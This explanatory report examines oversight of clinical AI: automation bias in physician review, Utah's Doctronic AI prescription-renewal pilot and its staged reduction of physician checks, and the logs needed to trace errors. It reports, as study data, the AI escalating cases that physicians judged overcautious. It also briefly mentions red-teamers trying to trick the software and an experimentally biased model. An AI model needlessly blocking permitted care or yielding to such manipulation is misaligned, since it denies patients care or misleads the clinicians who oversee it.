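Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human watchfulness is too unreliable to keep clinical AI safe. One reason is that good software makes people less attentive. A physician who has approved 200 sound drafts in a row has learned that checking rarely finds an error, and she may be reading quickly when the next draft contains a dangerous dose. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, calls this loss of attention vigilance decrement. In the formula, d tends to fall as e falls, so a hospital can't measure its reviewers' catch rate once and assume it will hold after the software improves.

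Even an attentive physician may have reasons to go along with the software. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify the decision in writing and may be liable if the tool was right, so accepting is easier to defend even if she thinks the tool is wrong. Toro-Tobon also objects that such arrangements shift responsibility for the software's safety from developers to physicians.

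Unaided physicians also get tired and miss things. A safeguard can be worth having even if it is unreliable, and it should be compared with the care that patients would otherwise receive. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study wrote better plans with AI even though they used its advice poorly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seeing an AI system's answers led skin specialists to correct 110 of their 736 initial answers and to replace 23 correct ones with wrong ones.

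This reply is persuasive when the drafts are good, but it doesn't show that vigilance should be the main safeguard. Suppose better software cuts the rate of harmful errors from 5% to 0.5%, and reviewers relax, so their catch rate drops from 60% to 20%. Errors that reach patients fall from 20 per 1,000 drafts to 4, almost entirely because of the software. Reviewers now prevent only one error per 1,000 drafts. At two minutes per draft, that takes about 33 hours of a physician's time for each error prevented, up from a little over an hour. A hospital might reasonably spend some of those hours on testing the software instead.

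Averages also hide a risk specific to software. Physicians' mistakes are scattered across patients and conditions, but a faulty model update can put the same mistake into every relevant draft overnight. Each reviewer may see only one or two examples, too few to reveal a pattern. Even if every physician reviews carefully, someone has to compare drafts across the whole hospital to find such a fault.

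### Remedies for weak review

The remedies with the most direct evidence change what reviewers see or when they see it. Many drafting systems link each claim to its source, as Stanford's discharge summaries did. Chanda and colleagues tested a related idea with 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer of the AI system CORA with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

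Physicians were more likely to give up their own answer when they thought a source supported CORA's, even if CORA was wrong. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's answer and in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none did.

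Those last numbers are small, and the experiment did not assign good and bad sources at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Links to a patient's record could also work better than links to a textbook, because "no drug allergies" is easier to verify than an interpretation of a guideline. Still, links will probably expose unsupported claims more reliably than wrong conclusions drawn from true claims, and, like Stanford's source tags, they do little to help reviewers find omissions.

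Explanations of how the software reached its answer are even less dependable for catching errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, one AI model was deliberately biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted body fat on the image, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The highlighting should have revealed the bias, but *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, reports that biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

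Another approach is to have the physician form her own view before she sees the draft. Xu's study supports this, because even physicians deferred more to the AI when its advice came first. A trial by Everett and colleagues gives less clear support. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians who decide first can also still be misled. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians recorded their own answers before they saw CORA's, but they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

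Writing a complete plan first would also use up most of the time the draft is meant to save. In a quicker version, the physician would read the patient's message and enter a likely diagnosis and the most dangerous alternative before seeing the draft. This takes perhaps 20 seconds and might have helped with the child who had ketoacidosis. A hospital could reserve this step for new symptoms and skip it for routine questions about appointments.

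A second AI check has done well in one trial so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, with its color based on the average rating from three language models from other families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

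The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score. Researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, and another model may spot these more easily than a mistake it would have made itself. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may make and miss the same errors. A green light on such an error could make the reviewer less careful than no light at all. The Nairobi clinics had a related problem with red alerts, which clinicians often left unresolved until managers coached them.

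The second model can also work on the draft before the physician sees it. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models gave safer advice when several of them worked together. This lowers the error rate of the drafts without demanding any of the reviewer's attention. A system could also withhold advice when its confidence is low, but *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this also increased false negatives, where people miss a problem that is there.

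A hospital could make Biro and colleagues' method a routine check by adding drafts with planted errors to the review queue. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The drafts would be for fictitious patients, some with a wrong dose and others with a missing test result, and the hospital would block them from release. It could then estimate d directly, with separate figures for false statements and omissions.

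The estimate would be useful for a department but hardly for one physician. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate probably lies between 50 and 70%. If one physician catches 6 of 10, her true rate could be from about 30 to 85%, which is far too wide a range to judge her by. The tests might also keep reviewers alert, because they would know that some drafts contain planted errors. The simulation in Baltimore and Washington measured only what physicians caught in a single session, so it can't show whether repeated testing has that effect.

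The evidence for limiting how many drafts a physician reviews is mostly indirect. AHRQ warns that people rely more on automation under time pressure and heavy workloads, so a limit is sensible. But the physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than most reviewers get, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. More time probably helps only if the physician uses it to consider more than the draft.

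A hospital could use its own planted errors to set a limit on how many drafts a clinician reviews per shift, by comparing catch rates at the start and end of a shift, or on quiet and busy days. If reviewers catch 60% of errors in their first 20 drafts and 30% after the fiftieth, the hospital has a good reason to set the limit well below 50. The limit would reduce the savings from the software, so managers should account for it before deciding that AI drafting saves money.

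## Prescription renewals and follow-up with less physician review

Utah is trying to reduce physician review rather than limit how many drafts each physician reviews. Physicians check every AI decision at first, later check decisions that have already taken effect, and finally check only a sample. The state started with prescription renewals. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI agent from Doctronic, a telehealth company, to renew medicines they already take.

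Utah law reserves that decision for licensed professionals. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and lets it waive such rules temporarily so that companies can test AI. This arrangement is often called a regulatory sandbox. The office and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a man taking lisinopril for high blood pressure has no refills left. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, sets out the steps for a renewal. He opens an account, proves his identity through an outside service and photographs his pill bottle. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies'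 prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.

The agent then asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about his other medicines and supplements, allergies, any recent illness, and whether he has had the blood tests the drug requires. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, the agent sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply to his pharmacy. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and he has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

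The agent has to escalate if the patient's answers conflict, if the case falls outside the guidelines, or if he might have a complication from the drug. He or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system. The physician who takes over works for Doctronic. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter who tried the service asked for a drug that was normally eligible, but the agent sent the reporter to a video consultation. The caution did no harm, because the reporter had recently refilled the prescription.

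The agreement lists about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections. Some, such as melatonin and the allergy drug loratadine, are available without a prescription. Others can do serious damage. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, and flecainide, which was on the original list, treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones.

### Three phases of review

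| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the pharmacy receives it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system |

The table follows the agreement, but other accounts differ. Axios and Becker's, citing Politico, report that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would make phase one much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which would mean checking renewals for about 100 patients instead of 1,000. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so some of these differences may be later changes.

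It is also unclear how well the software must perform before it can advance. Doctronic must measure how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault, but the agreement sets no minimum for any of these.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that in July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. It is uncertain whether the pilot had reached phase two by December 2026. The original 12 months ended in October, though Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year. If 250 patients were enough to complete phase one, spending seven months in that phase suggests either that few people used the service or that the state wanted more evidence before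 letting it advance.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months as percentages, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | Requests | What the reviewing physician thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | Agreed with 655, wanted more information on 65 |
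| Escalated to a physician | 280 | Agreed with 193, considered 87 overcautious |

The 65 disputed renewals matter most for the later phases. In phase one, a physician who wants a recent blood test can ask for it before the patient gets the drug. In phase two, the pharmacy could fill all 65 prescriptions before anyone noticed that the test was missing.

A second physician read the disputed cases and usually thought the first had been too demanding. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals, which would leave about 22 per 1,000 requests that neither approved. But by Fierce Healthcare's account, the second physician read only the disputed renewals, so this second review could only raise the agreement rate. If someone had also reread the other 655 and questioned even 5% of them, there would have been about 33 new disagreements.

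Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They had reason to want the pilot to succeed, and they judged each renewal from information that the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about dizziness, the reviewer might not know that the patient had fallen twice. The state has started an independent evaluation, whose results should carry more weight than the company's. The evaluation would be particularly useful if the evaluators contacted some patients themselves and decided on each renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation.

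The percentages also came without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%, and with 1,000, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

Even so, 91% is more informative than the figure of over 99% the state quoted earlier. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce described the earlier figure as the rate at which the AI's prescription recommendations matched those of physicians. That figure apparently comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases but the leading diagnosis in only 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and renewing a drug for a chronic condition is a different task from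 treating a new complaint.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a physician was approving every renewal, so this shows little about how the software would perform alone. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, but the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

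Doctronic sees the 87 overcautious escalations as room for improvement, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Fewer patients would then need a consultation, and the company would save money if it continued to offer those consultations free. But a less cautious system may also renew some prescriptions that the physicians thought needed a closer look. If, for example, the change avoided half of the unnecessary escalations but also let through 5% of the 193 justified ones, about 44 patients per 1,000 requests would avoid an unnecessary consultation and about 10 would miss one they needed. Whether that is a good trade depends on which drugs those 10 patients take. The state's AI office says it is in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

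### What 250 reviewed renewals can rule out

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^250, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. The reviewers could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1.2%. When reviewers find no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed. They still couldn't rule out a rate of 1%, at which 10,000 renewals would include about 100 serious errors.

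| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Upper limit on the true error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 12 per 1,000 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two together) | 2.4 per 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 |

The limit also applies only to a similar mix of drugs. Doctronic's list grouped drugs into broad classes, and the cardiovascular class contained both lisinopril, which millions of people take, and flecainide, which is much less common. The first 250 renewals in that class might have included none for flecainide. If the rule is 250 patients overall, as in the agreement, that averages little more than one patient per drug.

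The estimate also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. In the Baltimore-Washington simulation, physicians caught only about a third of the planted errors. If Doctronic's reviewers did no better, 250 renewals without a detected error would leave an upper limit of 3.6% on the serious error rate, three times as high. A change to the software also weakens the evidence, because the first 250 cases tested the old version. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford fears vendors will make major changes after a tool is approved without facing the same scrutiny again.

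Phase three is better at finding common problems than rare ones. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month and made 10 serious errors, physicians who checked a random 5% would have only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of those errors. If they checked 10%, the chance would be about 65%. A bad update that affected hundreds of patients would show up quickly. Physicians could find rare errors more efficiently by checking a larger share of renewals for the most dangerous drugs and a smaller share for vitamins and allergy pills.

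The state need not demand near-certainty before it lets the pilot advance, because patients who can't get renewals may stop taking drugs they need, and clinicians make mistakes with renewals too. But the state has not published the rate of serious errors in ordinary renewals, so it is hard to know whether an upper limit of 1.2% is acceptable.

### The licensing board and the state

In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. The signers wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and that each renewal requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgment, they warned, patients might stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

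The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the state's licensing division and AI office replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

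The state's answer is persuasive for phase one but does little to address the later phases, when patients would receive drugs that no physician had approved. The board, however, underestimates the software. Doctronic's agent asks about nearly everything on the board's list, probably more consistently than a busy clinic does. But it can't adjust a dose. If a man's blood pressure has risen and he needs more lisinopril, the agent helps him only if it recognizes this and escalates the case. A simple renewal would leave him undertreated, as the board fears.

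The board had a stronger case when it objected to being excluded. Its role is only advisory, but the state could easily have consulted it before the launch, and its members could have raised their concerns about particular drugs earlier. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, took a similar position in June. It wants no autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe, effective and fair. It argues that agreement between the AI and physicians is not enough, because an evaluation should also look for important problems the software missed. This objection applies to the five-month results, since two physicians who rely on the same incomplete interview can agree and both be wrong. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, in its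 *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), also rejects the idea that renewals are administrative work suitable for automation.

The college's demand makes it harder to gather evidence about renewals without prior approval, because when physicians catch every mistake in advance, it is harder to see what effect those mistakes would have had. One compromise would be to require strong independent results from phase one and then start phase two with the safest drugs. Physicians could review each renewal within a day, before most patients had finished their old supply.

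### How much of the record the AI should see

Critics also object that Doctronic doesn't need access to the patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not his kidney function or blood pressure, or that a specialist told him last week to stop taking a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, considers three options:

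- Doctronic must retrieve the record, or the patient must have a free telehealth visit.
- Doctronic must recommend one of these, but a patient can decline both and still get the renewal. The company records the reason.
- Nothing changes.

The office recommends the second option, arguing that ordinary renewals often rely on limited information too. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Requiring the full record could also exclude some of the people the pilot is supposed to help. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

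These comparisons are partly fair. The office admits that it has little data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. A pharmacist's emergency refill covers the patient for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed while they try to reach the prescriber, whereas Doctronic can take the prescriber's place for several refills. The office also acknowledges that long-term records matter most in managing chronic disease, and the pilot manages chronic disease.

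The office's other argument is weaker. It says that the full record would add only modest protection because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose physicians normally adjust by blood test, and metformin, for which the office considers kidney function relevant. In the same memorandum, the office proposes requiring recent blood tests for some drugs on the list.

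Those drug-by-drug rules may be the best part of the plan, because they require more information where it is most likely to change the decision, without making someone renewing an allergy spray retrieve a full medical record. The office wants flecainide removed. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the agent would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the patient to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. Anyone taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salts, would need a recent blood test.

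Utah later told the board that it had strengthened the record requirements, removed one drug and clarified who is liable. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state removed two drugs, so it may have removed another afterwards.

The case for the pilot still depends mostly on benefits that nobody has measured. The office and Doctronic both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. That share includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a quicker renewal wouldn't help them much. Many others forget their pills or stop because of side effects. The state planned to measure most benefits only in later phases, but an earlier estimate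 of how many Doctronic patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine would be useful.

### Acne, psychiatric drugs and exercise plans

Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. Legion Health has used a chatbot since April 2026 to renew 15 lower-risk psychiatric drugs for $19 a month, according to SocialMag's *L'Utah autorise les prescriptions médicales par intelligence artificielle*, a French article. In October, the state announced three others, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes:

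- August AI renews long-term medicines for stable adults. It checks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts.
- Expect Fitness writes home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Its software assigns a diagnosis from a questionnaire, and physical therapists review the plans at first.
- Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels for mild to moderate acne, including to patients who have never used them.

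Nolla's pilot goes furthest because the software prescribes a drug that no clinician has previously chosen for the patient. Patients photograph their face from five angles and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne and picks one of eight topical drugs. Two physicians check every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, prescriptions go straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, physicians check at least 10% each month.

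Unlike Doctronic under its original agreement, Nolla also has to meet explicit targets before each reduction in review. The AI's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions in at least 95% of cases, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a reason a patient must see a physician before getting the drug. Doctronic's 91% would have missed the 95% target, though its 97% after a second reading would have met it.

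A hundred patients is a small sample for testing whether the software catches hard stops. If 10 of them have one and the software catches all 10, it could still be missing up to about 26% of such cases. Nolla could test this more thoroughly with a few hundred invented patients before it treats any real ones. The stakes are lower than with blood thinners, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Overtreatment may be a larger concern, one that Brent Kious of the University of Utah shares, according to SocialMag. An app that sells acne treatment has little reason to advise a patient to do nothing.

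The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before its approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews, which is an improvement on having only the company's physicians judge its software. August AI and Expect Fitness need written permission from the regulators before reducing human oversight.

Utah's two large hospital groups, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined in (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Holland & Knight, which doesn't name the two health systems, describes their agreements as covering future AI pilots, so the commitment may be fairly open-ended. A hospital would have some advantages over Doctronic as a test site, because it already holds its patients' records and can see whether they come back with complications.

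ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, has started a program called ADVOCATE to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease. This is a harder task than renewing prescriptions. Managing heart failure often means changing doses as weight, blood pressure and kidney function change, and Doctronic's agreement forbids dose changes. Utah's staged review could be a model for testing such an agent, but the results for renewals would provide little evidence about its safety.

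### Follow-up calls and appointments

A physician can check a renewed prescription. But when an AI agent phones a patient after discharge or an operation, its most important decision is whether to involve a human, and it has to make that decision during the call.

For example, when calling a woman who went home two days after a knee replacement, the agent might ask about pain, fever, the wound, swelling in her calf and whether she has her medicines. Chest pain or breathlessness should lead to emergency advice and an immediate transfer to a person. A slightly red wound might justify a same-day call from a nurse. If everything sounds normal, the agent records the answers and ends the call. The hospital also needs a rule for vague answers and for patients who don't pick up, since they may be too ill to answer. Most patients in the first Nairobi study didn't pick up.

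Reviewing only the escalated calls would reveal unnecessary alarms but no missed complications. If 30 of 1,000 patients called had a complication, an agent that escalates 90% of the complications and 10% of the other calls would pass 124 patients to nurses and miss three complications. If the nurses then listened to a random 10% of the remaining 876 calls, they would have only about a 27% chance of hearing any of the three. It would be more useful to review the calls of patients who came to the emergency department within a week.

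Hospitals should be wary of vendors' figures on time saved. In OpenAI's AdventHealth example, staff still made the calls and could hear that a patient was short of breath, even if the software didn't record it. An agent that calls patients without staff might save far more time, but hospitals would need to compare its calls with nurses' calls to know whether it detects the same complications.

Booking appointments is less risky if someone has already decided how soon the patient needs to be seen, since a clerk can easily correct a wrong time or clinic. It is more dangerous when the agent has to judge the urgency itself. If it offers a patient with a worsening wound the next free appointment, three weeks away, the booking will look normal in the schedule and no physician will have a reason to review it.

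## How an error is traced after a draft is approved

If a patient comes to harm after a physician has approved a draft, the hospital has to find out where the mistake began before it can prevent the next one. The signed document seldom settles this. It reads as if the physician wrote all of it, whether she typed every line or accepted the software's text unchanged. An investigator would also need:

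- the notes, test results and conversation that the software received
- the instructions that the hospital and the vendor gave the model, and the model's exact version
- the draft as it stood before anyone touched it
- each later edit, with its time and the name of the person who made it
- the name of the clinician who signed, and how long she had the draft open
- the version that reached the patient

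The patient's printed copy of the summary is easy to overlook. A physician may correct the summary in the record an hour after the patient has gone home with the old version.

### An invented case: the missing blood test

A hypothetical 74-year-old man takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Too much of it causes bleeding, so patients need regular blood tests to check the dose. In hospital he starts an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, so he should have a blood test within a few days of going home. His discharge plan tells him to continue both medicines and see his primary care physician in four weeks, but doesn't mention a test. Nine days after discharge, he is in the emergency department with a bleeding stomach.

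The signed plan would look the same in each of these versions of the story:

| What went wrong | Notes in the record | Untouched draft | Physician's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ordered the test | No mention of a test | No test | None to this part |
| The software dropped it | Pharmacist asks for a test on Monday | No test | None to this part |
| The physician deleted it | Pharmacist asks for a test on Monday | Test on Monday | Removes the line |

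If nobody ordered the test, the draft matched the record. Perhaps the pharmacist mentioned the test on the ward round and assumed that a resident would enter it. Better software might have flagged that a patient on warfarin had a new antibiotic and no test date. The missing warning counts as a fault if the hospital bought the software to give advice rather than to summarize the notes. Either way, the hospital should look at how spoken recommendations become orders.

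If the draft left out a test that was in the pharmacist's note, the investigator has to check whether the model received that note. The hospital might send the software only physicians' notes, in which case a better model would make the same mistake and the hospital needs to change its settings. If the model did receive the note, the fault lies in the model or its instructions, and other patients on warfarin may have gone home with the same test missing from their plans. The hospital should look for those patients at once, without waiting for the investigation to finish. The reviewing physician also missed the omission, so the hospital has to address a weakness in its review as well.

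If the physician deleted the line, the edit history shows that she did it but not why. She may have been shortening a long draft, as the g-AMIE reviewers often did, or she may have believed that a clinic had already booked the test. Someone has to ask her, preferably while she still remembers. A hospital that had only the signed plan might attribute the error to the software and spend months changing a model that had correctly included the line.

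Without the original draft, the hospital can only estimate which explanation is likely. Suppose that in 1,000 discharges where the notes request a test, the software omits 50 of the requests and reviewers restore a third of those. That leaves about 33 plans without the test. If reviewers also delete 1% of the 950 tests the software included, they add about 10 more. The software would be the original cause in roughly three-quarters of the faulty plans. This estimate might help a hospital decide where to spend money, but it doesn't establish what happened to the man on warfarin, and judging his physician by it would be unfair.

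Running the software again is not a reliable substitute either, because language models usually have some randomness built in. The same notes can produce a draft with the test on one run and without it on the next. A hundred runs would give a fair idea of how often the software omits the test, but only if the hospital used the same model, the same instructions and the unamended notes from that afternoon.

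### Logs and provenance records

Electronic health record systems keep audit logs, which list who opened, changed or signed a document and when. Hospitals use these logs largely to catch staff who look at records without a good reason. An ordinary log may not show where a sentence in a treatment plan came from. Tracing the sentence requires a provenance record, which links the text to the model version and inputs that produced it and to the people who changed or approved it.

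In the warfarin case, the audit log might show that the physician had the plan open for 50 seconds and never opened the pharmacist's note. The provenance record would show whether the software had the note. The viewing time is poor evidence of how carefully she reviewed the plan. Fifty seconds may have been enough if she knew the patient well and had discussed the plan that morning, and a longer time could include a phone call she took with the draft on her screen.

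Text is harder to trace to its source if the draft is written outside the medical record. In Stanford's pilot, physicians received a new draft by email every morning. If a physician pasted a paragraph from Tuesday's email into Thursday's summary, an investigator would have to compare the summary with each morning's draft to find the source. Software that writes directly into the record can avoid this problem if it saves the first version instead of overwriting it at the first edit.

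Keeping the drafts would take little storage space. A 1,000-word draft takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit in about 6 gigabytes. The inputs are larger, but the hospital could instead store a list of the notes the software read and their versions, as long as the record system keeps old versions.

Deciding how long to keep the drafts is harder. Thirty days would be enough for the man on warfarin, whose bleed came quickly, but a forgotten follow-up scan might not be noticed for a year or more. That is a good reason to keep each draft as long as the approved document. One drawback is that a draft may contain a false diagnosis that the physician removed, and a colleague who found it later could mistake it for fact. Hospitals could reduce this risk by storing drafts apart from the chart that clinicians use. Another drawback is that lawyers may want to see the drafts.

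Vendors can also replace the model or reword its instructions without changing what the physician sees on screen. If a hospital doesn't log the version with each draft, it will be hard to tell whether a run of errors began with an update. The hospital could check for such changes by giving the software the same invented cases every week. If 200 of the cases call for a follow-up test and the software normally omits about four, a rise to 12 would be reason to call the vendor.

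Abridge, which sells note-taking software, says it tests new versions against earlier ones and then monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments (HealthDay, 2026). These checks should catch faults that clinicians notice, but they are less likely to catch the missing blood test, because a physician who overlooks an omission won't correct it and may still rate the draft highly.

### A death in Nairobi with a gap in the log

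After an infant died in the first Penda Health study, the investigators had the software's advice but no record of whether the clinician saw it, so they could not tell what needed fixing. If the alert never appeared, Penda had a technical fault to repair. If it appeared and the clinician dismissed it, the problem was more likely too many alerts or too little coaching. If the clinician agreed with it but could not act in time, none of these fixes would have helped.

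To tell these explanations apart, a hospital has to record from the first day whether a draft or warning appeared on the screen. Even a recorded click doesn't prove that the person who clicked read what was shown.

### Why incident reports miss the software's part

Hospitals learn of many errors through incident reports, which staff fill in when something goes wrong or nearly does. AHRQ warns that existing safety systems may miss AI errors, which can look plausible but be clinically inappropriate. The agency advises hospitals to add AI categories to their reporting systems, define what counts as an AI-related safety event and give staff a clear way to report one. It also advises them to train risk managers to recognize that AI can contribute to harm or obscure its source.

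The man on warfarin could easily be left out of the count. The emergency physician who treats his bleeding sees a plan signed by a colleague. If she files a report, she will probably choose "medication" or "discharge planning", because nothing she sees indicates that software was involved. The colleague may remember starting from a draft, but if she mentions it, she may be asked why she approved it.

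Hospitals also keep no record of most errors that reviewers catch. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, told reporters that he and his colleagues end up correcting the notes their AI software writes. He finds this tiresome, and filling in a form for each correction would add to the work. Yet a record of a hundred similar corrections would be a useful warning about later notes, which somebody may sign without reading closely.

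A hospital counts an AI error that reached a patient only if staff notice it, report it and mention the software in the report. If staff noticed 30% of these errors, reported half of those and mentioned the software in a third of the reports, the hospital would count only 5 of every 100. These percentages are invented, but even much better ones would leave a large undercount. With rates of 60%, 70% and 70%, the hospital would still count only about 29 of every 100.

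An AI category could also lead hospitals to blame the software wrongly. If staff tick the box whenever a draft was involved, the hospital will record a software error even in the version of the warfarin case where the physician deleted the test. A better form would automatically retrieve the original draft and model version whenever a document contains AI text. The person reporting could then describe what happened to the patient and let someone who has seen the full record determine the cause.

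Patients can also report errors. AHRQ suggests that they speak up when something in a summary, message or treatment plan looks wrong. A man who has taken warfarin for ten years may well know that he needs a blood test after starting an antibiotic, and he might notice that the plan omits it sooner than a hospital physician who met him that morning. But he can't report the omission as an AI error if nobody told him that AI had drafted the plan.

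### Classifying the errors

A hospital needs to describe errors consistently to tell whether the same ones keep happening. Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, set out a scheme for doing this in a study at the Spedali Civili hospital in Brescia, Italy. The researchers plan to enroll 200 heart and kidney patients and began collecting data in May 2026. The paper is a protocol, so it describes the method but has no results.

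The software in Brescia doesn't replace the physician's discharge report. It writes an additional document in simpler language, based on the report, a recording of the discharge conversation and a measure of how well the patient understands health information. The treating physician checks the document before the patient receives it, and sorts any errors into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
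|---|---|
| Factual error | A wrong dose or test result |
| Omission | A missing follow-up appointment |
| Hallucination | A therapy that nobody discussed or recorded |
| Language problem | A simplification that makes an instruction vague |
| Contradiction | Advice that conflicts with the discharge report |
| Presentation error | Steps in an illogical order |
| Formatting error | A broken list or table |

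The physician rates the problem's severity from 1 to 5 and records whether the problem seems to come from the source documents. She can either withhold the document or correct it, and the study records any corrections.

For the man on warfarin, the question about source documents is the most useful. His missing test would be classified as an omission whether nobody ordered it or the software dropped it, but only in the first case could the error be traced to the discharge report or the conversation. The scheme works less well when a physician deletes a correct line. Because she classifies only the software's errors, the research team would have to find her deletion among the recorded corrections.

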